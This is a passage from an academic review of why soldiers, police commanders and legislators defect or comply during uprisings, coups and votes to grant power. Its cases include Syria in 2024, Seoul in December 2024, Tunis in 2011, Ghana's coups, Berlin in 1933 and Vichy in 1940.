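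In Togo the conference called for the forced retirement of many senior officers, the arrest of some who were close to Eyadéma and a complete overhaul of recruitment. His officers had therefore judged the opposition's intentions correctly, and reassurance would have been false unless the conference dropped those demands. Their distrust was largely a matter of payoffs. In Benin, by contrast, an uncommitted officer might have been persuaded by a promise of safety from a civilian he already knew, though he would have doubted the same promise from a stranger.

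The two countries differed in other ways too. Morency-Laflamme notes that France supported the governments of former colonies that were aligned with it and undermined socialist ones. Benin was officially Marxist-Leninist until December 1989, so Togo's officers had better reason than Benin's to expect foreign help. Scholars also seem to classify Benin differently. Neu treats its army as stacked and as having gone over to the opposition, while Morency-Laflamme's comparison implies that Kérékou had stacked his army too little to create a loyal core.

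### Generals and the soldiers under them

Most of these comparisons treat an army as though it made one decision. Albrecht and Ohl (2016) distinguish senior commanders, who belong to the political elite as well as the army, from the people they command. Albrecht explains in The Washington Post that commanders usually obey at the start of an uprising because they prefer the limited but certain rewards of their position to a gamble on gaining more influence by leaving. Their subordinates have less to lose politically, may have poor prospects of promotion, and have to do the shooting and risk being shot. But subordinates also have less freedom to act on their preferences, and tend to follow a superior who can monitor and punish them.

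Mohsen's delay in Yemen fits the account of commanders. Protests had been going on for weeks when gunmen killed about fifty demonstrators in Sanaa on 18 March 2011. Three days later, Mohsen announced his support for the protesters. His grievances against Saleh went back years, so they cannot explain why he broke with him that week. The killings may have convinced him that Saleh would not last, or made it more dangerous to be associated with him. They also gave Mohsen a respectable reason to do something he may have wanted to do anyway. Several other commanders broke with Saleh on the same day, as we would expect if each had been watching the others.

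Because Mohsen controlled his soldiers' pay, his defection cost the president control of most of a division. In Syria the top commanders stayed, and at first they limited desertion by having the overlapping security services watch the troops. As the war went on they lost some of this control, and many lower-ranking soldiers joined the resistance or fled. Albrecht observes that these desertions left the army less able to fight but kept its structure in place, whereas the defection of whole units in Yemen hastened the government's collapse. One persuadable commander may therefore matter more to a regime than many persuadable conscripts.

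### Syria's army in 2011 and 2024

Syria lets us compare one army at two dates. In 2020 Bou Nassif described Bashar al-Assad as still firmly in place. In the Syrian chapter of *Endgames* (2020), he argues that ethnic stacking and family control had made Syria's forces impervious to both plotters and demonstrators. Sunni opponents never found enough Alawi officers willing to join them against the dynasty.

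On 27 November 2024 the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham and its allies attacked from north-western Syria. They took most of Aleppo within three days, Hama on 5 December and Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Russia. The army hardly defended the capital, even though Assad's family still ruled through a largely Alawi high command and the same overlapping security agencies.

Supporters of the structural account can reply that only the stacking had stayed the same. Inflation had reduced a soldier's pay to a few tens of dollars a month. Death, desertion and emigration had left the army with perhaps half its pre-war strength. Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought many of Assad's battles, had suffered heavy losses in its war with Israel and withdrawn many of its fighters. Iran was weaker too, and Russia was preoccupied with Ukraine. These changes probably explain why a rebel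 offensive could succeed in 2024 when earlier ones had failed.

Pay and troop numbers are less helpful in explaining why Assad's government fell in only eleven days, because they had hardly changed between 26 November and the first week of December, when the army was already in retreat. On 4 December Assad even ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers. Suppose a soldier earning $40 a month had thought there was a 90% chance the government would survive to pay him next month. His expected pay would have been $36. If the fall of Aleppo reduced that chance to 30%, his expected pay would have dropped to $18, even with a rise to $60.

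The Alawi commanders are the more revealing case. They still had a great deal to lose from the regime's fall, so by Bellin's reasoning they should have fought hard. But an officer with that much to lose has reason to fight only while he thinks fighting might save the regime, and has reason to escape early once he thinks it is lost. A post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, made the related point during the earlier uprisings that an officer has to fear punishment for defecting only if others are still willing to inflict it.

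Probably little of this was open to persuasion. Reuters reported that on 7 December Assad told about thirty military and security chiefs that Russian help was on its way. He left the country within hours. His commanders could compare his assurance with the rebels' advance on Homs, and the assurance did nothing visible to stop the collapse. The rebels' messages may have had more effect. The rebels offered safety to soldiers who gave up and told minorities that they had nothing to fear, and some soldiers probably stopped fighting sooner because they believed this. The promise proved unreliable for many Alawis. In March 2025 about 1,400 people, mostly Alawi civilians, died in massacres on the coast in which members of the new government's forces took part.

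Economic and military decay had made the regime what Edmond would call fragile, and news from the battlefield then set off its collapse. Since most of that news was true, Syria is better evidence for the power of expectations than of persuasion. Nor does it refute Bou Nassif's explanation of 2011, which was about how armies respond to civilian protest, because in 2024 the army faced an armed offensive. But "impervious" was too strong for an army whose loyalty had also depended on pay and foreign allies.

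### One night in Seoul

Comparing the South Korean officers who received orders on the night of 3 December 2024 comes closer to holding structure fixed. They served the same president under the same constitution, in an army without sectarian divisions, and most of them had to decide within a few hours. The table adds three officers to those already described and gives a fuller account of Kim Hyun-tae. It relies on what the officers later told the Assembly, the courts or reporters.

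| Officer | What he did | What he said he believed |
|---|---|---|
| Kwak Jong-keun, head of the Special Warfare Command | Sent troops to the Assembly but, by his own account, stopped them short of the chamber | Dragging out lawmakers would injure many people and make criminals of his men |
| Kim Hyun-tae, colonel under Kwak | Led special forces into the building | Said at first that Kwak had asked whether they could pull lawmakers out; later testified that nobody had ordered it |
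| Yeo In-hyung, head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command | Sent teams towards the Assembly and the election commission | Had advised the president against martial law months earlier, but thought a soldier must follow orders in a crisis |
| Jung Sung-woo, senior officer under Yeo | Told teams sent to obtain election servers not to enter | His legal officers had objected that it would be unlawful |

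The three top commanders, Kwak, Yeo and Lee Jin-woo, all sent troops. All three had taken up their posts in late 2023, and Yeo had attended the same high school as the president and the defence minister. The structural account would predict compliance from men in such carefully filled posts. Most of the clear variation was among lower-ranking officers, whom the plotters had less reason to select individually. Kim Hyun-tae led his men in, while Colonel Cho, whatever his motive, kept his reinforcements across the bridge and Colonel Kim Moon-sang delayed the helicopters.

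Cho and Kim Hyun-tae held the same rank, and each had a commander who was in contact with the president. But Kim led a unit that trains for sudden assaults, and it set out while the situation was still confused. Cho says he received his order after half past midnight. By then the country had been watching lawmakers and protesters gather at the Assembly for more than an hour. So the two colonels differed in their tasks and in what they could have known, as well as in whatever convictions they held.

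The election commission is a closer comparison, because two military bodies sent men there. Soldiers from the Intelligence Command entered its offices within minutes of the president's announcement and photographed the servers. Their commander had helped prepare the operation. Yeo's counterintelligence teams arrived later or stopped on the way, and did not go in. Jung had consulted his legal officers, who objected strongly. Along with the legal advice to the 1st Corps, this is the best evidence that an argument changed what a unit did that night. Jung's post and the criminal code stayed the same while his view of the order changed. But his legal officers may also have changed his stakes, since he could no longer claim that nobody had warned him.

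Opposition to martial law was not always enough to make an officer refuse orders. Yeo said that he had opposed it beforehand, and had even knelt before the president to say so, yet he carried out his orders. He already thought the plan was bad, so anyone who wanted him to refuse would have had to change his view of a soldier's duty. General Park An-su, the martial law commander, said that he had raised the need for a legal review of the decree, and that the defence minister told him it had already taken place. If his account is true, a false assurance from someone he was used to obeying may have been enough to get him to sign.

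The officers gave nearly all of these accounts after the attempt had failed, when prosecutors were deciding whom to charge. Kim told reporters in December 2024 that he and his men were victims whom the defence minister had used. In February 2025 he told the Constitutional Court that there had been no order to drag anyone out. Kwak described restraining his troops, but one of his brigade commanders testified that Kwak had passed on the president's instruction to break down the doors. Kwak may have done both at different moments. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court accepted that the president had told Kwak to get the lawmakers out, but this finding does not establish what Kwak believed when he heard the order.

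Records made during the night are better evidence than later statements of motive. The helicopters were late, regardless of how Kim Moon-sang now remembers his reasons. Records of Cho's phone calls and radio messages may eventually show when he stopped his units. But such records can't show what these officers would have said if martial law had succeeded. Some who now describe their slowness as resistance might then have attributed it to caution or traffic.

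### Explanations fitted afterwards

Bellin can partly answer the charge that she fitted her explanation to the events. In a 2004 article, she had already classified the armies of Tunisia and Egypt as highly institutionalised and Syria's as patrimonial. Seven years later, the two institutionalised armies abandoned their rulers and the Syrian high command stayed loyal. But this is a small test, because someone who knew only that two of the three armies would defect had a 1 in 3 chance of guessing which two.

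Her theory also doesn't specify the relative weight of its two main causes. When a patrimonial army faces an enormous peaceful crowd, its officers' interests favour shooting and the size of the crowd favours restraint. This happened in Sudan in April 2019. Omar al-Bashir had spent decades rewarding loyal officers and building rival forces, but his generals removed him after protesters surrounded the army's headquarters. Two months later, security forces killed more than a hundred people at the protesters' camp. Bellin's theory could explain the generals' decision to remove Bashir, but it could equally well have explained a decision to defend him.

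Bellin writes of a "chasm between explanation and prediction", by which she means that it is hard to predict where mass protests will break out. She considers the logic of the armies' behaviour confirmed, but her account of Egypt suggests that their behaviour is hard to predict too. Comparisons outside the Arab world have sometimes found the opposite pattern. Terence Lee, whose work the Duck of Minerva post describes, compared China in 1989 with Indonesia in 1998. China's more professional army stood by its regime, while Indonesia's more politicised army fragmented.

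Adding more causes makes this problem worse. In *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions*, Barany (2013) describes generals who must weigh several kinds of information, starting with the attributes and composition of their own forces. Real generals probably do something like this. But with half a dozen armies and a long list of considerations, a scholar who already knows the outcome can nearly always find considerations that favoured it. A fairer test would be to name the army, the commanders and the expected split before the crowd gathers, and say which cause should prevail if the causes conflict.

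## Reconstructed decisions: Tunis 2011, Ghana's coups, Berlin 1933 and Vichy 1940

Most comparisons of the 2011 uprisings, including those by Bellin, Barany and Pion-Berlin, treat Tunisia's army as the clearest case of an army abandoning its ruler. Researchers have since examined court statements, recorded telephone calls and interviews about President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali's last day in power, and several doubt that the army abandoned him. Because they reconstruct the day hour by hour, they can also ask what a particular officer believed when he acted, which nobody can learn by comparing whole armies.

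### Tunis, 14 January 2011

By Friday 14 January 2011, the uprising was four weeks old and 125 people had died, 96 of them shot by the security forces. The night before, President Ben Ali had admitted mistakes on television and promised not to stand for president again. Nejib Chebbi, a leading opponent, welcomed the speech, and several opposition figures agreed to join a televised debate on Friday evening. *How Erroneous Beliefs Trigger Authoritarian Collapse* (Wolf 2025) reconstructs the day from 206 court statements, 99 interviews, video footage and recorded calls, and concludes that hardly anyone expected the president to leave that day.

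Dozens of the president's relatives had spent the night at his palace. Many belonged to his wife's family, the Trabelsis, whom the protesters hated for their wealth. At about noon they went to the airport, where they had to wait because their planes were not ready and many had left their passports at home. Pictures of them in the VIP lounge spread on social media. Ben Ali told his staff to prepare the presidential plane to take his wife and children to Saudi Arabia, where they would stay until he had restored order. At about 4 p.m. his family persuaded him to come with them as far as the airport.

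Half an hour later Colonel Major Samir Tarhouni, head of the police's Antiterrorism Brigade, got a call from his wife, who worked at the airport. She told him the presidential plane was about to leave with Ben Ali on board. Tarhouni concluded that the regime was finished and set off with a few of his men to arrest the Trabelsis. He later testified that he was dismayed that the security forces were about to shoot unarmed people while the whole family escaped. The defence minister, the army's chief of staff and the head of presidential security tried to find out who had given him his orders. When they realised nobody had, they tried to stop him. Tarhouni told Jallal Boudriga, who commanded another security force, that the president was fleeing, but Boudriga did not believe it at first.

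News of a rogue unit at the airport alarmed Ali Seriati, the head of presidential security. According to Ben Ali, Seriati insisted that he fly to Jeddah with his family and stay there for a few hours, until the security agencies could guarantee his safety. The plane took off at 5:47. The report that Tarhouni's wife had given him was false at 4:30, but by acting on it he helped make it true by the time the plane left.

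Crowds in the centre of Tunis began to celebrate, and foreign news outlets reported that President Ben Ali had fled. At about 6:15 the prime minister, Mohamed Ghannouchi, met the defence and interior ministers and the army's chief of staff. Ghannouchi recalls the defence minister warning that there would be a bloodbath if Ben Ali tried to return. At 6:45 Ghannouchi announced on television that he was taking over as interim president under Article 56 of the constitution. That article only let a president delegate his powers by decree, which Ben Ali had not done. When Ben Ali landed that night, he told his pilot to prepare to fly him home the next day, but the pilot flew back without him on the new authorities' orders.

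Wolf attributes the regime's fall to three mistaken beliefs. Tarhouni thought Ben Ali was fleeing, Ben Ali thought he could soon return, and nearly everyone else thought he had left for good. She tests each belief by asking what would probably have happened without it.

Her case is strongest for Tarhouni. The Trabelsis had been at the airport for more than four hours, and the public knew it, but he did nothing until his wife called. His rank, his pay and presumably his opinion of the family did not change between 4:25 and 4:35, but his beliefs about the president did. This comes close to showing that beliefs alone can change an officer's choice, although his wife seems only to have been passing on what she had heard.

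Wolf suggests that Ben Ali could have countered the public's belief that he had fled by announcing at once that he was only taking his family to safety. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan did something similar during the Turkish coup attempt of 2016, when he spoke to the nation from a mobile phone while some opponents were already cheering his supposed escape. Wolf also mentions Charles de Gaulle's visit to Baden-Baden in 1968, which she says lasted a week, but he was there for only a few hours and spoke on French radio the next day. His example suggests that a leader can survive a mysterious absence if he ends it quickly, which Ben Ali could not do on a five-hour flight.

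Wolf thinks the regime might well have survived, at least in the short term, if Ben Ali had stayed, because his ministers would not have dared to confront him in person. But she accepts that nobody can know whether the protests would have died down. Suppose they had a 60% chance of bringing him down by the end of March even if he had stayed. The mistakes would then have deprived him of a 40% chance of lasting beyond March, but more likely they would only have changed the date of his fall. The protesters were strong enough to force Ghannouchi out as well on 27 February, though Wolf replies that the apparent victory of 14 January had encouraged them.

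She also thinks the beliefs arose partly from how Ben Ali ruled. He had concentrated power in his own hands and given his relatives important posts. This cut him off from accurate news, made his relatives targets, and made it easy to believe that he would flee with them. The structure of the regime therefore helps explain why people believed this rumour, but not why Tarhouni heard it at 4:30.

### Who defected in Tunis

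The evidence that the army stayed loyal is fairly good. General Rachid Ammar, its chief of staff, told a court on 25 January 2011 that he had supported Ben Ali throughout and had waited for his instructions. This was an unpopular thing to say while protesters were still in the streets. In a cordial, recorded phone call from the plane, Ben Ali also asked Ammar when he should return, which he would hardly have done if he thought the general had betrayed him. Soldiers had also killed protesters during the uprising, which contradicts the common story that the army refused to fire.

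French press accounts report that Ammar disobeyed once, by refusing to use troops against the rebel units at the airport. This is hard to reconcile with the testimony that he tried to stop Tarhouni. But an officer may refuse to start a battle between two of the state's own forces without changing sides.

The clearest defectors were three colonels from special units of the police and the National Guard. Estimates of their supporters range from a few dozen to 170 men. Ben Ali had relied on the police far more than on the army, which he kept out of politics and away from its rewards. If material rewards decided loyalty, the army should have defected first.

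If Tunisia's army belongs with those that obeyed, the two factors that Pion-Berlin and his colleagues found only in disobedient armies are no longer unique to them. Bellin also explains a defection that may not have happened. Her broader idea might still hold, since an officer with a secure career outside politics may see no need to defect, but then the same facts could explain either defection or obedience.

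Jean-Baptiste Gallopin, a sociologist, gives the colonels a larger part than Wolf does. He drew on interviews and a leaked 1,200-page judicial investigation, and the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *When Militaries Turn Against Authoritarians* (2025) summarises his findings. Officers facing a huge crowd want to avoid a massacre and a fight among themselves. Each also wants to end up on the same side as his peers, because an officer who stands alone may be ruined or killed. So once the regime's collapse looks possible, they look for signs of what the others will do, and small or false signs can be enough to sway them.

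In Tunis the signs came from the leader, almost certainly Tarhouni, of an elite force guarding the Interior Ministry. His messages to the heads of similar units were "alternately enigmatic, emphatic, and dissembling", and those commanders followed him one after another. This version of that day leaves the most room for persuasion. Tarhouni could not promote or pay the other commanders, and he moved them by what he led them to believe was happening. But Boudriga doubted a similar story, so the message did not work on everyone. The commanders who followed Tarhouni may also have disliked the Trabelsis enough to want an excuse to join him.

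Gallopin and Wolf disagree about how far the defection spread. Wolf writes that Tarhouni's move set off no cascade and that officials were still trying to arrest him after Ben Ali had left. Gallopin describes a series of decisions that stripped Ben Ali of his protection. Both could be right if the cascade stopped after three units and Seriati, hearing only fragments, thought it was larger.

Gallopin's account also needs to explain armies that hold together. In Beijing in 1989, according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, the first attempt to clear Tiananmen Square failed because of confusion and insubordination. Deng Xiaoping then signalled unmistakably that he meant to crush the protest, and the party brought in troops from remote regions and indoctrinated them intensively, so that they all expected the protesters to lose. The indoctrination shaped the soldiers' beliefs. Bringing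 them from far away was a decision about recruitment and position, though it probably also made them easier to indoctrinate.

Mekouar (2017), in *Police Collapse in Authoritarian Regimes*, puts more weight on structure. Following Levitsky and Way, he explains the quick collapse of Tunisia's police mainly by the low cohesion and limited reach of the security forces. He adds that when people hide their real opinions, they can harm a dictator as well as protect him, because his inner circle overestimates the loyalty of the lower ranks. On this account, Tarhouni's call from his wife was one of many events that could have exposed a weak force. Correcting the leaders' mistaken view of their policemen would have made the leaders more careful, but it would not have made the policemen more loyal.

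Other interviews raise the possibility that the regime fell with no elite defection at all. About thirty people, including ministers, presidential advisers, businessmen and officials, spoke to researchers in Tunis between 2014 and 2016. Their accounts suggest that the chain of command among the regime's leading figures held to the end. One senior officer said that the generals had not much liked the repression but had not disobeyed. This interpretation does not count the airport rebellion as elite defection because it treats colonels as too junior to belong to the elite. But under this report's functional definition, Tarhouni was a gatekeeper, because the president could not safely leave his family at the airport without the cooperation of armed men like him.

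The interviews are still a useful check on both accounts. If the ministers never planned to leave Ben Ali, their grievances and stakes cannot have been pushing them out for weeks. But the ministers also let Ghannouchi replace him within an hour of his departure. Their interest in keeping their posts and staying out of danger may have remained constant, even if it favored loyalty to Ben Ali at 5 p.m. and accepting Ghannouchi at 6:45.

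Hundman and Parkinson (2019), in *Rogues, degenerates, and heroes*, argue that officers disobey when an order makes them feel a conflict between their military role and their role in another network, such as a family, a home region or a circle of comrades. They developed the theory from a Chinese commander in the Sino-French War of 1883–85 and a Palestinian officer in the Lebanese civil war. In Tunis, though, the call from Tarhouni's wife gave him news that other commanders lacked, rather than a competing duty. An officer's place in a network can therefore shape his choice by affecting what he hears, and a dataset that recorded his unit, rank and pay would not capture this.

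### Ghana's coups and the appearance of success

Gallopin drew on the work of the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied deliberate attempts to create the kind of belief that spread through Tunis by accident. For *Seizing Power* (2014), Singh interviewed people involved in Ghana's many coup attempts and used a dataset of attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. He thinks most officers want above all to avoid a civil war inside the army, so they support whichever side they expect the others to support, and plotters win by making it appear that they have already won. He rejects the idea that a coup is a battle, which the side with more firepower wins, or that it resembles an election, in which officers back the side they prefer.

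Coup plotters so often go first to the radio station because of what a broadcast tells officers about each other. In the early hours of 24 February 1966, army units moved against Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, who was travelling in Asia. Colonel Emmanuel Kotoka announced on the radio that the army had taken over while the presidential guard was still resisting at Nkrumah's residence. An officer in a distant barracks could not check the claim, but he knew that every other officer had heard it too. In the formal models, this shared knowledge gives a broadcast its force, so he might accept the claim even if he suspected that it was premature.

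A coup can fail even after its leaders seize the radio station. In April 1967 Lieutenant Samuel Arthur led about 120 soldiers into Accra. They killed Kotoka, by then a general, and seized the station, but the attempt failed the same day. Senior officers with far more troops had good reason to doubt that a lieutenant spoke for the army.

In Singh's figures, coup attempts led from the top of the armed forces succeeded about 68% of the time, those from the middle ranks about 41% and those from the bottom about 28%. Rank is structural because it is settled long before the attempt begins. A chief of staff can call the other commanders to a meeting and tell them what is going to happen. A colonel has to use his own unit to seize a visible target, and a sergeant may have to start by mutinying against the colonel. Even if all three broadcast the same words, officers will find them most convincing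 from the chief of staff, because he is the most likely to be obeyed.

Position gives some people much better means of persuading, so position and persuasion do not really compete as explanations here. But going by Singh's rates, rank would account for only about 11% of the variation between success and failure if the three ranks had made equal numbers of attempts. The rest would include the effects of planning, luck, loyal units and expectations. Low rank could be a larger disadvantage than the rates suggest, because plotters choose when to act and the lieutenants who tried may have had unusually good opportunities.

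Two mutinies in Ghana in 1979 allow a rare comparison, because neither Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings's rank nor the soldiers' pay changed much in the three weeks between them. Rawlings led the first in Accra on 15 May. It was small and failed, and the authorities put him on trial. His attacks on corrupt senior officers made him popular with ordinary soldiers. On 4 June some of them freed him and took him to the radio station, and by the end of the day the military government had fallen. By then the soldiers had learned who he was, and that many of their comrades were as angry as they were. The result still depended on fighting, and the army's commander, Major General Neville Odartey-Wellington, was killed while organising resistance to the mutiny.

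Coups led by senior officials can also fail. The men who tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB. But they left Boris Yeltsin at liberty, and the state television news that evening showed him standing on a tank and denouncing them. At their press conference, their nominal leader's hands visibly shook. Officers watching this had reason to doubt that the plotters had won, and the attempt collapsed in three days. On Singh's reasoning, the plotters failed to make their victory look certain despite having every advantage of position.

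His theory is easiest to misuse once the outcome is known. A researcher can say that the leaders of a successful coup created the expectation of success and that the leaders of a failed one did not. To avoid circular reasoning, the researcher has to show what officers expected before the result was clear. The Ghanaian interviews help because they cover failed attempts as well as successful ones. But an officer who stayed in his barracks because he was frightened or hoping for promotion has reason to remember that he wanted to avoid bloodshed.

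### Berlin, 23 March 1933

Legislators leave a better record than plotters because they decide on a known day and their votes are counted. Ermakoff's *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008) examines two occasions when a parliament gave up its powers. On 23 March 1933, the German Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws and alter the constitution for four years. On 10 July 1940, the French National Assembly, meeting at Vichy, gave full powers to Marshal Philippe Pétain.

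Ermakoff calls the votes in Berlin in 1933 and Vichy in 1940 abdications. They differ from ordinary surrender because the losers also declare the transfer of power legitimate. In both cases, many who voted yes belonged to parties that had defended the constitution until then. He explains his reasoning about Berlin in a later Politika essay, *Abdication and political collapse*, which tests the three usual explanations.

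The Enabling Act needed two-thirds of the votes, more than the Nazis and their nationalist allies had. It passed by 444 to 94 with the support of the Catholic Centre Party, the Bavarian People's Party and the small German State Party. All 94 social democrats who could attend voted against it. The communist deputies were in jail or in hiding.

Coercion, the most obvious explanation, did not by itself produce the Centre's yes vote. Nazi activists had beaten and threatened their opponents for weeks, and on the day of the vote a crowd outside the hall demanded full powers and warned that there would otherwise be trouble. But Ermakoff points to the social democrats, who were in more danger than the Centre's deputies and still voted no, even though some of them had thought that abstaining might let their party survive alongside the new government. The comparison is imperfect, because the Centre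 could hope to get something in return for its votes, while the social democrats had little to bargain with.

Apart from any effect on the Centre's courage, coercion made it much harder to defeat the bill by persuasion, because the Nazis kept opponents out of the hall. With 538 deputies voting, two-thirds came to 359, so 86 of the 444 deputies who voted yes would have had to vote no to defeat the bill. The Centre had about 73 seats, too few to do this alone but enough with the Bavarian People's Party's 19. If the 81 communists and the 26 missing social democrats had been there to vote no, 15 changed votes would have been enough.

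A second explanation is that the deputies misjudged Hitler. Oskar Farny, a former Centre deputy, said in his denazification questionnaire that nobody in 1933 could have known where Hitler was heading. The party's papers contradict him. Its chairman, Ludwig Kaas, warned of a Nazi dictatorship in the party bulletin of 24 February. In early March a confidential memo for party officials discussed the fate of the Catholic party in Fascist Italy and passed on rumours that the Centre would be next. Politika concludes that the deputies' claims of ignorance resulted from their choice rather than causing it, because people who have given in look for reasons that make giving in seem sensible.

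This refutes the claim that the deputies didn't know Hitler's aims, but it is less convincing against subtler mistakes. A deputy could know that Hitler wanted total power and still overestimate how long it would take him to get it, or how far a friendly vote would protect Catholic schools and civil servants in the meantime.

The third explanation is that the Centre secretly agreed with much of what Hitler wanted, since many of its members favoured a hierarchical society. Ermakoff thinks willing collaborators would not have agonised as these deputies did. At the party's meeting that morning, the former chancellor Heinrich Brüning called the bill "the most monstrous thing that has ever been requested from a parliament". At the afternoon meeting, Christine Teusch, Helene Weber and Joseph Wirth spoke against it. The party still voted for it as a bloc a few hours later. Four days after the vote,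 another deputy, Friedrich Dessauer, wrote to Brüning that the decision had been one of the hardest of his life.

Ermakoff explains the vote by alignment, which *Ruling Oneself Out* defines as "the act of making oneself indistinguishable from others" (quoted in *Non-action in times of catastrophe*). A few deputies will resist whatever their colleagues do, and a few will give in as soon as it benefits them. Those in between don't want to be alone on either side. They look to their colleagues for guidance, but their colleagues are looking to them, so for a time the group could either resist or give in.

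He distinguishes several ways out of this. Sequential alignment is a cascade like the one among Kuran's ministers, in which each public commitment leads the next person to commit. Local knowledge is what members learn by privately sounding out the people around them, from which they infer what the group will do. In tacit alignment, members guess how everyone will react to a public event without speaking to one another. A person can therefore vote for a measure that he and most of the group oppose if he thinks the group will support it.

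The best single piece of evidence comes from Kaas. According to the diary notes of Clara Siebert, another deputy, he told the Centre's meeting before the vote that nobody could bear the responsibility of voting alone, and that "the vote needs to be depersonalized". Kaas assumed that members disagreed and offered them a way to escape the choice. A deputy could be persuaded without changing his mind about Hitler or expecting any new reward, as long as he believed that the others would vote together.

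But Kaas was the chairman and, like Singh's generals, could influence expectations in a way that Teusch, Weber and Wirth could not. He may also have made the remark because he already wanted a yes vote and saw that an appeal to unity was the easiest way to get one. In that case, alignment explains how his followers voted but not why he wanted a yes vote.

The French nobles' renunciation of their privileges on the night of 4 August 1789 shows sequential alignment more clearly. Two nobles proposed abolishing feudal rights, and speakers from the Third Estate then attacked feudal abuses. Other nobles reacted angrily. After a moment of hesitation, the duc du Châtelet declared that he gave up all his feudal rights, and within hours nobles, clergy and towns were competing to give up theirs. Politika argues against treating this as mass delirium, because the enthusiasm came after Châtelet's statement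 and so cannot explain what preceded it. Peasant revolts had weakened the nobles' position, but the nobles' first reaction suggests that the evening could have turned into a quarrel.

### Vichy, 10 July 1940

Chemins de mémoire's *10 July 1940* gives the French vote as 570 to 80, with 20 abstentions. An essay in the American magazine VQR puts it at 569 to 80, with 17 not voting. As in Berlin, the chamber was incomplete. The communists had lost their seats after the German-Soviet pact, and deputies who had sailed to North Africa on the ship *Massilia* could not take part. Others had died in the fighting or could not reach Vichy.

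Pierre Laval, the minister who steered the bill through, tried hard to win over the undecided. According to VQR, he spread a false rumour that General Weygand and his staff were planning a coup, so that giving power to Pétain would look like the lesser evil and even a defence of civilian authority. He also promised in the marshal's name that the two chambers would continue to function, with "diminished activity". The rumour was meant to persuade, and the promise, like those in the transition pacts, also offered an inducement.

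Neither is likely to have decided the result. To defeat the bill by a simple majority, 246 of the 570 who voted yes would have had to vote no, so Laval could only have made the difference if at least that many yes votes depended on him. But if deputies were following one another, a few prominent members could have brought hundreds with them. The landslide therefore doesn't show that the result was never in doubt, because alignment can produce a landslide from an almost evenly divided group. Only evidence about what deputies expected in the days before the vote can distinguish a result that was never in doubt from one produced by alignment.

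In a rival account, Wieviorka's *Orphans of the Republic* argues that most legislators made a considered decision to support Pétain, influenced by their political culture and the regions they came from. It rejects the description of the vote as a day of dupes, on which legislators were too ignorant or too frightened to think about the consequences. A deputy who had decided for such reasons before he reached Vichy had much less need to watch his colleagues. Yet a regional pattern in the votes could also fit Ermakoff's account, because deputies from the same area knew one another and were likely to discuss their votes. The pattern therefore doesn't show whether like-minded deputies decided separately or together.

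The sociologist Ari Adut argued for more ordinary motives in *Interest, Collusion, and Alignment* (2010), a critical evaluation of Ermakoff's book. He pointed to the coercive pressure on the deputies in July 1940 and to how widely they expected retaliation. He also thought that Ermakoff should not play down opportunism. A defeated country was about to get a new government with posts to fill and enemies to punish, and a politician could see which vote would serve him better. If most deputies reasoned this way, they acted alike because they faced the same incentives, and alignment adds little to the explanation.

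Ermakoff replied to his critics in *Motives and Alignments* (2010), accepting that a theory of decisions must address motives and subjective perceptions. In his later essay, he allows for Adut's point to some extent. He writes that some members of a threatened group defect because they think it will probably benefit them, but that identical votes do not prove identical motives. He places opportunists and committed resisters at opposite extremes, and he thinks the larger group between them decides the outcome.

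The disagreement is partly about how many deputies belonged to each group. Opportunists had to predict the result, since voting for Pétain would benefit them only if he won. An opportunist and a waverer might therefore both watch the same colleagues, one to find the winner and the other to avoid standing alone. One difference should be visible in the records. If most deputies were opportunists, those with the most to gain from the new regime should have committed first, and a shift among their friends should have mattered only when it changed the likely result. If most were aligning with their friends, even deputies who were sure the bill would pass should have changed their vote when their friends did. Kaas's appeal and Dessauer's letter are evidence of the motive to align in Berlin, but they are not evidence about Vichy.

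### Testimony and the choice of cases

This method is most useful for detecting a change of belief when nothing else changed, and Tarhouni's half-hour is the best example. Its main weakness is that most of the evidence for what people believed comes from their own explanations afterwards.

Seriati's evidence about Tunis shows how difficult this can be. He told a court that he had convinced Ben Ali days earlier to go into exile, which would mean that the departure was planned and that Tarhouni's wife was nearly right. Wolf rejects this because many former officials falsely claimed a part in removing the dictator, and because Seriati lost badly from the president's fall and spent three years in prison. This is reasonable, but Ben Ali also had a motive to misrepresent what happened. He issued his version through a lawyer in June 2011, when he was facing trial in his absence, and a president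 would rather say he was tricked into a short trip than admit he ran away. His recorded call to Ammar is much better evidence, because he made it before he knew the outcome.

By the same rule, Siebert's diary and Dessauer's letter of 27 March are better evidence for the German case than Farny's questionnaire, which he completed when a former deputy's career could depend on having been deceived. Even a record made on the day, though, doesn't always reveal a cause. A diary can show that Kaas asked for unity, but not how many deputies would have voted no if he hadn't.

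Most of these reconstructions share a weakness with the early transition studies: they leave out days when nothing extraordinary happened. Hundman and Parkinson examined two officers in depth and ten more in an appendix, and all of them disobeyed. These cases show how disobedience can come about, but to show how often divided loyalties lead to it, they would also need officers with similar loyalties who obeyed. Singh's dataset is stronger here because it includes failed coups, though it omits plots abandoned before any attempt.

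Wolf may likewise be right about the effect of a false report in Tunis, but that would not show what effect such reports usually have. Estimating that would require searching the police logs and call records of surviving regimes for officers who heard the same kind of news as Tarhouni and stayed where they were.

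## Surveys and experiments on officers, politicians and officials

An experiment can provide a comparison group of similar people who did not hear the news, which the reconstructions lack. Researchers split a sample at random, give one part a message and compare the answers. Rank, pay and origin will be about the same in both parts on average, so any difference too large for chance must come from the message. But researchers cannot ethically tell a random half of an army's colonels that a coup is under way, so nearly all the experiments on soldiers measure what they say. Some of the experiments on civilians in office measure what they did.

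### Soldiers asked about protesters

The largest survey took place in Algeria during the Hirak, the peaceful protests of 2019–20 that drove President Bouteflika from office. In *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, Grewal (2023) argues that stacked armies usually repress and neglected ones usually defect, but armies the ruler has bought with money and influence could do either. He expected messages to matter most in this last kind of army, such as Algeria's. He used Facebook advertisements to recruit 2,235 people who said they were serving or former military personnel. A third were on active duty, and only 70 were senior officers.

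Grewal asked respondents whether "the military" would refuse an order to repress the protesters, and 73.5% thought it would. He did not ask what they themselves would do, partly to protect them and partly because soldiers act on what they expect of one another. A message that changed the answers may therefore have changed respondents' own willingness to refuse, what they expected their comrades to do, or both.

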